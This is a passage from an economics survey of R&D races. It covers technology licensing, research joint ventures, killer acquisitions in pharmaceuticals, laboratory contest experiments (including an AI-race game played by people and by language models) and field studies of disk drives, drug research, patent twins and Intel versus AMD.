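| Leader buys the laggard and closes its laboratory | 64.2 | 2.8 years | 56.1 | 2.3 years |
| Leader buys the laggard and runs both laboratories | 73.0 | 1.9 years | 62.3 | 1.3 years |

The licence brings the discovery soonest, but buying the rival always earns the firms more. If the laggard would otherwise have stayed in the race, closing its laboratory delays the discovery by more than a year, while buying the laboratory and running it causes only a slight delay. If the laggard was about to quit, buying the laboratory and running it speeds up the discovery.

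### Selling the laggard an intermediate result

A licence for the first-stage result puts the laggard level with the leader. In the example without fixed costs, this lowers the value of the leader's position by 22.7 and raises the value of the laggard's by 24.9, so any fee between those figures leaves both better off. In general, the firms gain from a licence if two level positions are together worth more than a leading position and a trailing one.

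Grossman and Shapiro identify two opposing effects of a licence. It spares the laggard from repeating the leader's work, but it also starts the most expensive phase of the race, which the firms might have avoided if the leader had won first. A larger prize makes that phase more intense. If the prize in the example were 400 instead of 100, a licence would lower the firms' combined value from 267 to 260. In their simulations, licences between active firms raised combined value most often when the prize was small, interest rates were high, or research costs rose steeply with speed.

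A licence can also keep a laggard from quitting the race. Granting one is usually unprofitable for the leader, as in the table's example with fixed costs, but Grossman and Shapiro found that it could be profitable when the firms were in a great hurry.

The prospect of a licence changes how hard firms work before anyone has a result to sell. In the example, each firm works at 0.352 in the first stage without licensing, 0.367 if the leader keeps the whole gain from licensing, and 0.340 if the laggard gets it. Grossman and Shapiro note that firms may therefore want to rule out licensing in advance, though they may struggle to make that promise binding.

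Private information can easily prevent such a narrow bargain. A leader that overestimated the laggard's gain by a tenth and tried to charge the full amount would ask for 27.4 and lose the sale. The laggard also needs to know what it is buying, but a leader that shows too much reveals the result without being paid. Even making an offer can hurt the leader if the laggard doubted that the first stage was feasible, because the offer removes that doubt.

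*Optimal Technology Sharing Strategies in Dynamic Games of R&D* finds that firms usually become less willing to share technology as they get closer to selling a product. Sharing avoids duplicated work and speeds up research, but it also strengthens a rival, which matters more as the product nears the market. The pattern can reverse if competing sellers would earn very little or if the firms differ in research ability.

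### When the firms are good at different things

The gains from a licence can be much larger when each firm is better at a different part of the work. *Patents, imitation and licensing in an asymmetric dynamic R&D race* (Fershtman and Markovich, 2009) gives the example of a small drug company that is good at finding new drugs and a large one that is better at developing them. Fershtman and Markovich numerically solved a six-stage race in which one firm has low costs in the first three stages and the other in the last three. The winner earns a monopoly profit worth 300 if only it can sell the product, and each firm earns a quarter of that if both can.

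The table shows their results when a firm's costs in its weak stages are five times those in its strong ones.

| | Patent at the end, no sharing | Patent at the end, licensing allowed | Free imitation at every stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research spending | 109.8 | 71.4 | 44.8 |
| Average length of the race, in quarters | 34.0 | 17.2 | 30.8 |
| Firms' combined value | 4.9 | 109.1 | 17.5 |
| Consumers' gain | 57.4 | 90.2 | 181.6 |

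In a six-stage race between an early-stage specialist and a late-stage specialist, without sharing, the late specialist never starts and the early specialist struggles through all six stages. With licensing, the early specialist completes three stages, sells the results to the late specialist and leaves. The late specialist finishes the work and has the market to itself. The race takes half as long, and both firms gain.

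When costs in the weak stages are only twice as high, licensing shortens the race from 12.9 quarters to 12.1 and leaves the firms' combined value almost unchanged. In that case, the early specialist sells its results only to a rival one stage behind, and keeps racing afterwards. Firms with equal abilities never sell a licence in this model, but they do gain from one in the worked example above, because research costs work differently there.

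In the table, consumers are best off under free imitation because two firms compete to sell the product from the start, even though the discovery takes much longer than under licensing. Free imitation works only if the firms are different enough for each to know which stages it is responsible for. If they had equal abilities and the same prize, neither would do research, since each would benefit from the other's work.

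The firms might do better still if they promised to share everything for free, as Fershtman and Markovich show for markets with mild competition between two sellers. But the promise fails if each firm can reconsider at every stage. A firm that has finished the last stage will not give away its result. A firm one stage earlier can foresee this, so it has no reason to share either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier stage.

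### Licensing the finished invention

A firm can also win the race and then license the invention to its rival. Katz and Ordover (1990), in *R&D Cooperation and Competition*, treat such licensing as a form of cooperation after the research is done. Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *On the Licensing of Innovations*, found that firms will not license major innovations for a fixed fee, while equally efficient firms tend to license minor ones.

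In a standard model of two firms that choose how much to produce, the winner of a race may license a small invention but keep a large one to itself. Suppose each extra unit on the market lowers the price by 1, and both firms' unit costs start 10 below the highest price any customer would pay. If only the winner uses an invention that cuts unit costs by 1, it earns a profit of 16 and the loser earns 9. If both use it, their combined profit rises from 25 to 26.9, so a licence is profitable. An invention that cuts unit costs by 8 almost drives the loser out of the market. Sharing it would bring back competition and lower the combined profit from 75.6 to 72, so the winner doesn't license it.

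Firms that expect a licence may care less or more about winning, depending on the fee. With the small invention, winning is worth 7 more than losing if there is no licence. With a licence, the difference falls to 5.1 if the loser gets the whole gain from it, stays at 7 if they split the gain equally, and rises to 8.9 if the winner gets it all.

In Katz and Shapiro's *R&D Rivalry with Licensing or Imitation* (1987), the loser of a race may benefit from its rival's discovery, because the invention later spreads through licences or copying. The usual results about races can then fail. Katz and Shapiro find that an industry's leading firms tend to develop minor innovations, but develop major ones only if imitation is difficult. A leading firm has an advantage to protect, and a major invention that anyone can copy may help its rivals more than it helps the firm.

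### Sharing the research itself

Firms in a research joint venture agree, before the work starts, to share its costs or results. Grossman and Shapiro consider a venture that covers only the first stage of the race in their model. The firms set their first-stage budgets together and both receive the result, then race for the prize.

In the worked example, the joint venture raises the firms' combined value at the start from 35.9 to 40.7. Each firm works at a rate of 0.202 in the first stage instead of 0.352, and then at the usual 0.696 in the second. The slower first stage and faster second stage nearly offset each other, so the discovery takes about 3.2 years on average instead of 3.1. However, the venture guarantees that its members will go through the costly last stage as equals. If each laboratory has a fixed cost of 5 a year, the venture is worth slightly less to them than racing (18.4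 against 18.6), because without it the firm that lost the first stage would have closed.

A joint venture is more attractive if research leaks to rivals anyway. In 1988 Claude d'Aspremont and Alexis Jacquemin modelled two firms that do research to cut their costs, where part of each firm's cost reduction spills over to the other and there is no prize for being first. A firm that sets its research budget alone ignores the effect on its rival's profits. That effect can be positive or negative, because the research helps the rival through the spillover but also makes the firm a stronger competitor. In their model, firms that set budgets jointly do more research than firms that act separately if the spillover is above 50 per cent, and less if it is below.

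In 1992, Morton Kamien, Eitan Muller and Israel Zang treated sharing results and setting budgets together as separate choices a venture could make. The table applies d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's formulas to the market described above, with each firm paying x² to cut its own unit cost by x.

| Arrangement | Cut in each firm's unit cost | Research spending per firm | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
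| Separate budgets, 20% spillover | 3.2 | 6.9 | 12.3 |
| Joint budgets, 20% spillover | 1.9 | 2.5 | 13.2 |
| Separate budgets, all results shared | 2.9 | 2.0 | 16.3 |
| Joint budgets, all results shared | 8.0 | 16.0 | 20.0 |

When firms share results but keep separate budgets, each relies on the other's work, so costs fall by less than if they had shared nothing extra. Kamien and colleagues found the same, and also found that ventures that share results and set budgets jointly usually bring the greatest combined benefit to firms and customers. Firms earn more under every kind of agreement in the table, including those that slow technical progress, so their enthusiasm for a venture is weak evidence of its effect on innovation.

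Katz (1986), in *An Analysis of Cooperative Research and Development*, finds that industry-wide research agreements tend to benefit society when firms do not compete hard in selling their products, when research would leak anyway, when firms can share most of what they learn, and when the agreement covers basic research rather than product development. But a deal that only lets firms use each other's results royalty-free reduces innovation. Che and Yang (2011), in *Patent Protection with a Cooperative R&D Option*, find that patents can weaken the incentive to do research when firms must compete, but always strengthen it when firms can choose to do the research together.

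In the simplest kind of agreement, the members of a joint venture coordinate their R&D budgets but share no laboratory. Grossman and Shapiro doubt that antitrust authorities would approve such a venture. Like any agreement to go slowly, it would also need some means of enforcement.

### Buying a project in order to stop it

A buyout avoids this problem because one owner sets both budgets, and may set one of them to zero. *Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2021) studies incumbents that buy a young company to end a project that would have competed with their own product.

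Their argument combines the replacement effect and the efficiency effect described earlier. Suppose an incumbent's monopoly is worth 90. A start-up has a drug with a 50 per cent chance of success, and finishing its development would cost 12. If the drug succeeds, the incumbent and the start-up will each have a business worth 40. If the incumbent owned both drugs, its business would be worth 100.

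At a development cost of 12, the start-up would finish the drug, because it expects to earn 20 and make a profit of 8. The incumbent would not, because it would gain only 10 from a second successful drug, or 5 on average. But leaving the start-up independent costs the incumbent 25 on average, which is half the difference between 90 and 40. The incumbent would therefore pay up to 25 for a company worth 8 and then shut the project down. It would do the same at any development cost between 5 and 20. Below 5 it would finish the drug, and above 20 the start-up would have given up on its own.

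Cunningham and colleagues predict fewer such purchases in markets with many competitors, because a new drug then takes most of its sales from other firms' products. They also predict fewer when the incumbent's patent will soon expire, because the incumbent has less profit left to protect. An incumbent that is better at developing drugs could be more willing to finish the project, but in the example it would need to be four times as likely to succeed as the start-up.

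To test the argument, Cunningham and colleagues followed 16,015 drug projects that 4,637 companies started between 1989 and 2010. Other firms bought the companies behind about 22 per cent of the projects. In nearly a quarter of those cases, the buyer already had a drug or project that treated the same disease in the same way, which they call an overlap. They checked each project every year for signs of progress, such as a new trial or a patent application, whoever owned the project.

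After a purchase, projects that overlapped with the buyer's were 23.4 per cent less likely to show progress in a given year than other purchased projects. The two groups had developed at similar rates in the three years before purchase. The drop came from projects that stopped at once and never restarted. Projects that continued progressed at about the same rate whether or not they overlapped.

The companies did not report most terminations, so Cunningham and colleagues had to infer them from a lack of activity. Purchases were not random either. A buyer with a similar drug understands the science best and might simply be quicker to recognise a poor project. Several findings count against that explanation:

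- The drop occurred in markets with few competing drugs. In markets with many, there was no significant difference.
- Overlapping deals clustered just below the size at which American law requires firms to notify the antitrust authorities. Other deals did not.
- Among drugs bought in deals up to 5 per cent below that size, owners launched 1.8 per cent and dropped 94.6 per cent. For deals up to 5 per cent above it, the figures were 9.1 and 83.3 per cent. There was no such difference around a made-up threshold.

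Cunningham and colleagues also tested whether buyers wanted something other than the project. The results held when the purchased company had only one drug, so buyers were not just choosing the best of several. Buyers' later drugs were no more chemically similar to the ones they had bought. Only 22 per cent of the purchased companies' inventors went on to work for the buyer, and those who did produced fewer patents than before. There is weaker evidence that buyers are less likely to end purchased projects when their own patents are about to expire, because it comes from a small sample and changes with the method of comparison.

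"Killer Acquisitions" estimates that between 5.3 and 7.4 per cent of the drug company acquisitions in its sample, or about 46 to 63 a year, were made to kill a project, and that without them the industry would develop over 4 per cent more of its projects. One suspected case is Synacthen, a synthetic rival to Questcor's drug Acthar, which treats infantile spasms and other rare conditions. Questcor bought the American rights to Synacthen in 2013 and did not develop the drug. America's Federal Trade Commission later accused the company of protecting a monopoly.

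These purchases may still encourage earlier innovation, since people may start more drug companies if they expect to be able to sell them. Cunningham and colleagues therefore consider the overall effect on society ambiguous. Founders may also choose projects because those projects threaten an incumbent, whatever their value to patients.

New companies are also a problem for the buyer. Suppose a third firm with an equally good laboratory joins the one-stage race. If all three race separately, each has a position worth 19.1. If two merge, the merged firm is worth 40.6, a gain of only about 2.5, compared with 12 when there is no third firm. The outsider's position rises to 23.0, more than either merging firm's half. Each firm would therefore prefer the other two to merge, and a buyer that paid the full price for one rival before the third appeared would have overpaid.

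## Laboratory experiments on races and tug-of-war contests

In a laboratory, researchers can fix the prize, the costs and the starting positions of a race, then record what people do when they are ahead or behind. Some experiments reproduce the patent races described earlier. Others use contests made up of separate battles, for which theory predicts more precisely when a laggard should give up.

### The tug-of-war

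In a tug-of-war, a player wins by getting a set number of steps ahead. Each battle moves the contest one step towards its winner, so a laggard can undo any lead and the contest could go on forever. Konrad and Kovenock (2005, *Equilibrium and Efficiency in the Tug-of-War*) analysed the version in which each battle is an all-pay contest. In equilibrium, the players compete in at most two adjacent positions, called "tipping states". In every other position, one player advances without opposition.

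Suppose two equal players compete for a prize of 100, a lead of three steps wins, and each battle of delay reduces the value of winning by 10 per cent. The winner of the first battle takes the prize two battles later, so the first battle is worth 81. The players together spend 81 on it, on average, and nothing afterwards. The loser of the first battle gives up because winning the next one would only return it to the level position, which is worth nothing in an all-pay contest.

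Unequal players may spend nothing. If the prize is worth 100 to one player and 70 to the other, the stronger player wins from a level start without any effort. They compete only when the stronger player is one or two steps behind. The stronger player still wins the next battle 86 per cent of the time when it is one step behind. When it is two steps behind, and one battle from defeat, it wins about one time in three. In a single battle for the same prize, the two players would have spent about 60 in total. Konrad and Kovenock (2006) note that splitting a conflict into stages can reduce total spending.

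### Early wins

In American presidential primaries, states vote one after another to choose each party's candidate. Klumpp and Polborn (2005), in *Primaries and the New Hampshire Effect*, modelled these primaries as a series of battles in which spending raises a candidate's chance of winning each state. In the model, candidates spend heavily in the first state, and the winner there becomes more likely to win later states.

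In equilibrium, each player in a best-of-three Tullock contest for a prize of 100 spends 16.4 on the first battle. The winner then spends 14.1 on the second and the loser only 4.7, because of the discouragement effect. If the loser wins the second battle, each player spends 25 on the third. Total spending averages 64, compared with 75 if all three battles took place at once.

### When long contests use up the prize

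Economists call total spending as a share of the prize "rent dissipation". Deng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests*, prove that it stays below 100 per cent in every contest that can end after a finite number of battles. They also show that a longer contest need not bring rent dissipation closer to 100 per cent.

The table gives total spending as a share of the prize under three rules, for equal players who do not discount the future and fight each battle as a Tullock contest.

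| Number needed to win | First to that many wins | That many wins ahead | That many wins in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 64% | 63% | 68% |
| 3 | 64% | 63% | 78% |

Under the first two rules, only the number of wins matters, not their order, a property Deng and colleagues call exchangeability. An early win therefore keeps its value, and a lead can grow until the laggard stops trying. Under the third rule, a single loss wipes out the leader's progress. As the required number of consecutive wins grows, total spending approaches the whole prize.

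Deng and colleagues give a general condition for this. The leader must still have reason to work, and the laggard must always have a good enough chance of reversing the lead. A tug-of-war meets the condition if chance events sometimes return it to the starting position. In their view, competition over emerging technologies can be similar, because a change in the environment can undo an established lead.

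Falling behind can also make a player try harder if the penalty for losing is severe enough. Deng and colleagues cite a 2014 paper in which Alan Gelder showed that the laggard may then far outperform the leader. Firms raced harder for the same reason when a rival's win would hurt them.

### Patent races in the laboratory

*Racing with Uncertainty*, David Zizzo's 2002 test of Harris and Vickers's model, found that several of the model's predictions failed. Leaders did not outspend laggards who were close behind, the size of the gap mostly did not affect investment as predicted, and a wide gap did not leave one player racing almost alone. Tied players did invest more near the finish, but this is weak support for the model because people generally invested more as they progressed, for reasons Zizzo could not explain.

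In a 2010 article, Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo studied races that continue after each discovery. Players' choices changed less with prizes and costs than feedback equilibrium predicts. Quantal response equilibrium, a version of the theory that allows for mistakes, fitted much better. It assumes that players choose better options more often than worse ones, but not always, and that everyone takes the others' mistakes into account.

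Later results were closer to the theory. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Sinda Kassab and Huan Xie tested a version of Fudenberg and colleagues' race with delayed observation. In each round, a player could add 0, 1 or 2 points to their knowledge, at a cost of 0, 0.2 or 0.8. If both players invested, each gained an extra point from the other's research. The first to reach 16 points won 20. If both got there in the same round, the player with more points won, and tied players split the prize.

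Kassab and Xie had 94 people each play ten races against changing opponents. Some races started level and others with a gap of two or four points. As in the original model, a laggard two or more points behind should quit, and tied players should choose two points every round.

About 95 per cent of the players who started ahead won, and tied players worked hardest. But small leads did not end the competition, as the table shows.

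| Gap | Laggard invests 0 / 1 / 2 points | Leader invests 0 / 1 / 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 21% / 18% / 61% | 3% / 24% / 73% |
| 3 points | 33% / 21% / 47% | 3% / 53% / 44% |
| 4 points | 53% / 16% / 31% | 4% / 45% / 51% |
| Prediction | 100% / 0% / 0% | 0% / 100% / 0% |

Once the gap reached five points, laggards quit about 94 per cent of the time. Participants seem to have understood that they should give up when far behind, but they waited for a larger gap than the theory predicts. Their choices moved closer to equilibrium in the second half of each session.

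In races to 16 points that started with a gap of two, excess competition cost the players about 20 per cent of what they could have earned together, although the theory predicts no loss. In races that started level, they lost 27 per cent, less than the predicted 38. In some of those races one player pulled ahead, and the players then spent less.

Kassab and Xie also describe a 2005 experiment by Damiano Silipo, in which players could choose whether to do research jointly. Players who started in equal positions cooperated more often than those who started in unequal ones, but they stopped cooperating as they neared the finish, as the theory of technology sharing predicts.

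In 2018, Aghion, Bechtold, Cassar and Herz published a laboratory test of step-by-step innovation. They made competition tougher by lowering the profits of firms that were level with their rivals. According to Kassab and Xie's summary, level firms then invested significantly more and laggards invested less. Both results match the model of Aghion, Harris and colleagues.

### Battles in the laboratory

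Shakun Mago, Roman Sheremeta and Andrew Yates ran best-of-three Tullock contests in 2013. Adding a small prize for each battle raised effort and giving luck a larger role lowered it, as theory predicts. The incentives of the contest explained why an early winner tends to keep winning, and the researchers found no sign that winning worked by raising a player's confidence. Players spent significantly more than predicted, and some spent far more than others.

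Laboratory contests modelled on primaries gave similarly mixed results. The winner of the first battle won the whole contest far more often than the loser, as Klumpp and Polborn's model predicts. But the loser of the first battle did not cut spending in the second, and the winner spent more instead of less. Total spending was therefore higher when the battles were fought in sequence than when they were fought all at once, the opposite of what the model predicts.

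Cary Deck and Roman Sheremeta ran tug-of-war contests in which the higher spender won each battle. Players often spent less than predicted on the first battle and more than predicted on later ones, and they tended to spend more as the contest went on. In the theory, a wider winning margin, a smaller prize and greater impatience all reduce spending by making the first battle worth less. Deck and Sheremeta chose sizes for these changes that should have had the same effect, but widening the margin reduced spending more than either of the others. Players may have found it hard to see that a distant finish can make the first battle decisive.

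### Why players spend too much

People in these experiments usually spend more than equilibrium predicts, especially when they are behind. One explanation is that they enjoy winning for its own sake. Suppose winning a battle in the best-of-three contest above is worth an extra 10 to a player. The loser of the first battle would then spend 8.1 on the second instead of 4.7, an increase of 72 per cent, while the winner's spending would rise by only 26 per cent, from 14.1 to 17.7. The proportional increase is larger for laggards because their other reasons to continue are weak.

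But this explanation predicts that the loser will still cut its spending sharply, from 18.2 in the first battle to 8.1 in the second. Even if each battle were worth an extra 50, half as much as the main prize, the loser would cut its spending from 26.6 to 21.5. In the experiment on sequential battles, losers did not cut back at all.

Players may also continue because they have already spent a lot, even though money they cannot recover (a sunk cost) should not affect later choices. The rising bids in Deck and Sheremeta's contests fit this explanation. A constant wish to win would not explain the rise, since a player who returns to the same position should make the same bid. However, the longest contests may be those between two stubborn players, in which case the average bid would rise with time even if nobody changed their behaviour.

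Mistakes explain more of the evidence than a wish to win or sunk costs do. A laggard who should spend nothing can only err by spending too much. In Kassab and Xie's races, tied players should have chosen the highest effort in every round, so they could only err by spending too little. On average they did spend less than predicted, which neither a wish to win nor sunk costs would cause. Players also improved with practice, which suggests mistakes, as does Breitmoser and colleagues' result that a theory with errors fits best. All three explanations can be partly right, though, and none of these experiments could measure how much each contributes.

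### A race with safe and unsafe moves

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people recruited online, each of whom played a company in a race for technological supremacy. In every round, each player chose a safe move, which advanced them by one step, or an unsafe move, which advanced them by 1.5 steps. An unsafe move also earned 1.4 units more in that round than a safe move, whatever the opponent did.

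The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one. The player who was further ahead won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. A winner could then suffer a setback that wiped out all their earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of the winner's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

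In a race of nine rounds, the average length, two players who always played safe would earn 59 each. If both always played unsafe, they would expect to earn about 61 each at the 10 per cent maximum, 27 at 60 per cent and 7 at 90 per cent. But a player whose opponent always plays safe needs only one unsafe move to win the whole prize, and would expect to earn about 99 even at the 90 per cent maximum.

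Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main hypotheses before collecting data. They expected people to play safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60. They also expected people's general attitude to risk, which they measured with a choice between gambles, to predict unsafe play. The data supported neither hypothesis. Players chose the unsafe move 56 per cent of the time at both levels of risk, and their choice of gamble did not predict their moves.

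Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10 per cent group after seeing the first results. Players in that group chose the unsafe move 64 per cent of the time, a difference that was only just significant in the main sample. The groups took part at different times, and 69 per cent of the 10 per cent group came from South Africa, compared with 23 per cent of the 60 per cent group. After adjusting for nationality and other characteristics, they found no significant difference between the three groups.

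Their other findings come from exploratory analyses, which they chose after seeing the data. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The clearest result is that players tended to copy unsafe moves. If a player had just played safe, an unsafe move by the opponent raised the player's odds of choosing unsafe next by about 83 per cent.

The evidence about position is much weaker, although the paper's title refers to position. The table uses the estimates from the fullest version of the analysis.

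| Moves in the previous round | Change in the odds of an unsafe move for each step ahead |
|---|---|
| Both safe | 26% lower |
| Only the opponent's unsafe | 7% lower |
| Only the player's own unsafe | 19% higher |
| Both unsafe | 23% higher |

Being behind was linked to more unsafe play mainly when both players had just played safe, which happened in a minority of rounds. That link was barely significant (p = 0.048), and was not significant when the analysis left out each player's first move. In a simpler analysis that did not separate the four cases, players who were ahead were slightly more likely to play unsafe. In the preregistered analysis, neither position (p = 0.064) nor the opponent's last move (p = 0.057) was significant at the 5 per cent level.

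Position is also hard to separate from behaviour, because unsafe moves put a player ahead. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that their estimates do not show that one round's moves cause the next round's. Laggards might play unsafe because they have given up, rather than to catch up. Only a winner can suffer a setback, so a player who expects to lose can collect the extra 1.4 units a round from unsafe play at no risk.

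Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model in which players copy successful strategies. It predicts that unsafe play falls as the risk rises, but it fits the data best when players choose their strategies mostly at random. When players strongly favour copying success, the model predicts unsafe play about 99, 98 and 2 per cent of the time in the three groups, far from what people did.

### Language models as players

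Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play the same race. They collected 60 sets of moves from each model and compared them with those of 340 people from the original experiment.

Over the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe move 56 per cent of the time. The models ranged from 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 chose it 22 and 33 per cent of the time. GPT-5.4-nano, at 54 per cent, was close to the human average, but more than half of its races fit none of the eleven common patterns of play that Pham and colleagues identified. The human players showed all eleven patterns, while most models showed only a few.

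The models also reacted to different things than people did. The opponent's last move best predicted what people did next. The gap between the players mattered most for GPT-5-nano, and the level of risk mattered most for two of Google's models.

In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano played unsafe 33 per cent of the time in last place and 20 per cent in first, which looks like a laggard taking more risk because it is behind. When its instructions told it to accept more risk, it played unsafe more often in first place than in last. Pham and colleagues suspect this happened because a model that plays unsafe more often is more likely to be in the lead. GPT-5.4-nano played unsafe about equally often in every position.

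Instructions changed behaviour more than position did. Moving from the most cautious description of a player to the most daring raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured attitudes to risk were almost unrelated to unsafe play.

A model can choose a legal move without understanding the race. Pham and colleagues tested an eighth, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the rules. It recalled them correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out how a round changed the race only 22 per cent of the time. Its moves also changed when the researchers replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with letters. They did not run the same test on the seven models they compared with people, so those models' moves may not reflect a strategy.

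### Small stakes

In Kassab and Xie's races, the prize was worth five Canadian dollars and a round at full effort cost 20 cents, so a laggard who kept going lost little. In the race with safe and unsafe moves, each unsafe move earned an extra three pence. Laggards might give up sooner if persistence cost them months of salaries, as it does in real R&D. However, managers who spend investors' money may be just as willing to continue as players spending pennies.

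Laboratory players may also invest because they have little else to do. In Kassab and Xie's experiment, a player who quit had to wait for the race to end. A firm that quits can move its researchers to another project, so it has a reason to leave that the players did not have.

Most laboratory contests use university volunteers, who have no experience of running research. Fernández Domingos and Han recruited a wider group online, but their players also decided alone and within two minutes. Practice may matter more than background, since Kassab and Xie's players moved closer to equilibrium over ten similar races. A firm may run a particular race only once, so its choices could resemble those in the players' first races, where laggards were slowest to give up.

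## Field evidence on how firms respond to rivals' progress

Outside the laboratory, economists have trouble telling who is ahead in a race. Firms keep their progress secret, and a laggard's abandoned project may leave no record. Even when progress is visible, a pattern that looks like rivalry can have another cause.

More capable firms tend to be ahead and to spend more, so leaders may outspend laggards even if neither is responding to the other. Rivals also hear the same news. If a university discovers a new enzyme and ten drug companies raise their research budgets, they may all be reacting to the discovery rather than to each other.

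Product cycles can make a laggard seem to be catching up, even if the firms ignore each other. If two firms each launch a new product every two years, in alternate years, the firm that launched most recently is ahead and the other always launches next, so every innovation comes from the laggard.

### Disk drives and mainframes

Hard disk drives suit this research because rival products are easy to compare on size and storage capacity. Lerner (1997), in *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, found that disk-drive makers that trailed the leader innovated more, after accounting for technological opportunity, limits on firms' financing, and firms entering and leaving the industry.

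The pattern was weaker among firms that made drives for their own use and where there were many entrants, two cases in which rivalry should matter less. Product cycles alone would not explain the difference, since firms that make drives for themselves have product cycles too.

Lerner took his finding that laggards work harder as support for Reinganum's race, in which an incumbent goes slowly to prolong its existing profits. But laggards also work harder in Doraszelski's model, where the leader's stock of knowledge replaces some of its current R&D. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing how much the existing profits matter.

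Igami studied disk-drive makers between 1981 and 1998, when established firms were slower than entrants to adopt a new generation of drives. He built a model of the firms' decisions, fitted it to data from industry publications, and used it to measure how each motive affected the timing of adoption. In Igami (2013), a draft of the study, the sales that new drives would take from old ones explain at least 51 per cent of the delay. Established firms moved later despite a substantial cost advantage and strong reasons to preempt rivals. The 51 per cent estimate depends on the assumption that firms looked ahead and chose the most profitable date to adopt.

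*Strategic Innovation and Technology Adoption in an Evolving Industry* covers disk drives from 1977 to 1997 and finds that leadership persisted once a generation of drives matured. Small firms sold their own products early in a generation and licensed their innovations once it matured. A laggard's best opportunity may therefore come when the technology changes.

Doraszelski also cites Khanna (1995), *Racing behavior technological evolution in the high-end computer industry*, as evidence that laggards catch up in at least some industries. But it can be hard to tell which firm is the laggard in such an industry. Iansiti and Khanna (1995), in *Technological Evolution, System Architecture and the Obsolescence of Firm Capabilities*, found that mainframe performance improved gradually for customers while the components inside changed abruptly, often making firms' existing skills obsolete. A firm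 could therefore be behind in performance but ahead in the components the next generation would need.

### Drug companies that do not seem to race

Cockburn and Henderson (1994), in *Racing To Invest?*, tested whether drug companies race at all. Ten companies, five American and five European, gave them confidential records of spending on individual research programmes, such as a search for drugs that lower blood pressure in a particular way. Together the companies accounted for about a quarter of the world's pharmaceutical research spending. Cockburn later described the work in *Risk and Return* (Office of Health Economics, 1999).

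Cockburn compared a simple race to a gold rush, in which everyone hurries to the site of an announced find and each nugget one miner digs up leaves fewer for the rest. If drug research worked like this, companies would increase their spending together, and one company's success would reduce the others' chances.

Cockburn and Henderson needed to know when new opportunities appeared so that they could separate firms' responses to rivals from their responses to shared news. Their most successful method was to find the 100 most cited life sciences papers each year and treat each as a signal to start work.

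Cockburn and Henderson found that the best predictor of a programme's budget was its budget the year before. Rivals' spending was only weakly correlated with the programme's budget, and the correlation disappeared after controlling for new scientific opportunities. Changes in rivals' budgets were not correlated with each other either.

Cockburn and Henderson found that a rival's success did not reduce a company's own chances. A company whose competitors were 10 per cent more productive than average, measured by important patents per dollar of research, was about 2 per cent more productive itself. They concluded that companies learn from each other's research.

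The test could still miss racing. In the two-stage worked example, the two firms' yearly spending has a correlation of about 0.5 over the whole race, because both spend most when they are level at the last stage. In the version with fixed costs, where the firm that loses the first stage closes, the correlation is about −0.45. A sample containing both kinds of race could show no correlation, even though every firm was responding to its rival.

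Cockburn made a similar point about head starts, since a laggard that gives up would weaken the link between rivals' budgets. He and Henderson studied only drug discovery, and firms may behave differently during clinical trials. Their results count most strongly against the extreme models in which firms spend the whole value of the prize trying to win it.

### Patents filed within months of each other

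Thompson and Kuhn (2017), in *Does Winning a Patent Race lead to more follow-on Innovation?*, identified patent races across many industries. The US patent office normally keeps an application secret for 18 months, so two firms can apply for the same invention without knowing about each other. When this happens, the examiner rejects the overlapping claims in the later application and cites the earlier one.

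Thompson and Kuhn searched the text of about 4.2 million documents from patent examiners for such rejections. They called two applications "patent twins" if firms filed them within 18 months of each other. In one pair, Cardiac Pacemakers applied in April 2005 for a patent on a way to identify cardiac events. Pacesetter applied eight months later with an overlapping claim and had to settle for narrower protection.

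By this measure, 10 to 11 per cent of patents were in races. The share was about 16 per cent in computing and 5 per cent in biotechnology.

To measure the effect of winning, Thompson and Kuhn compared winners and losers that filed within six months of each other, since small accidents could decide who filed first. The winning and losing firms were similar in size and earlier patenting. Among the 100 firms with the most patents, the share of races each firm won looked much like the result of repeated coin tosses.

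Winners of patent races were 11 per cent more likely than losers to do related follow-on research, and did 14 per cent more of it, measured by how often each firm's later patents cited its own patent from the race. The winners' later patents were also closer in content to the original, which suggests losers were working around the winner's claims. The gap in follow-on research could come from winners doing more, losers doing less, or both.

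Thompson and Kuhn found no difference in total research spending or profits between winning and losing firms. Large companies run many races at once and win about half of the close ones, so one result hardly changes the company as a whole. Most losing applicants still received a patent, though often a narrower one, so these races were not winner-takes-all.

The citation analysis leaves out abandoned applications, which made up about 33 per cent of losing applications and 18 per cent of winning ones. If firms mostly abandoned their weakest work, the remaining losing applications were better than average, so the true effect of winning may be larger than 14 per cent. The method also misses any race in which the laggard quit before applying. The study measures the effect of winning, but because the applications were secret, it cannot show how a firm reacts when it sees a rival pull ahead.

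### Intel and AMD

Doraszelski gives the example of Intel's response to Transmeta, a smaller chip designer. In 2000 Transmeta introduced Crusoe, a low-power processor that could run software written for Intel's chips. Intel led the market but was behind on power consumption. It promised a Pentium III that would match Crusoe's power consumption in the first half of 2001, and new technologies for 2002 or 2003 that would put it ahead. These were only promises, and Intel may have made them partly to discourage customers from switching.

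Goettler and Gordon (2011), in *Does AMD spur Intel to innovate more?*, estimated how AMD, Intel's main rival, affected Intel's research. They modeled both firms' prices and research spending, and customers' decisions about when to replace their computers, then used the model to simulate the industry without AMD.

In the simulation, product quality improved 4.2 per cent faster when Intel had no rival. If quality doubled every 24 months with AMD present, it would double about every 23 months without AMD, and chips would be about 16 per cent better after ten years. But Intel would also charge more, and customers would be worse off by $12 billion a year.

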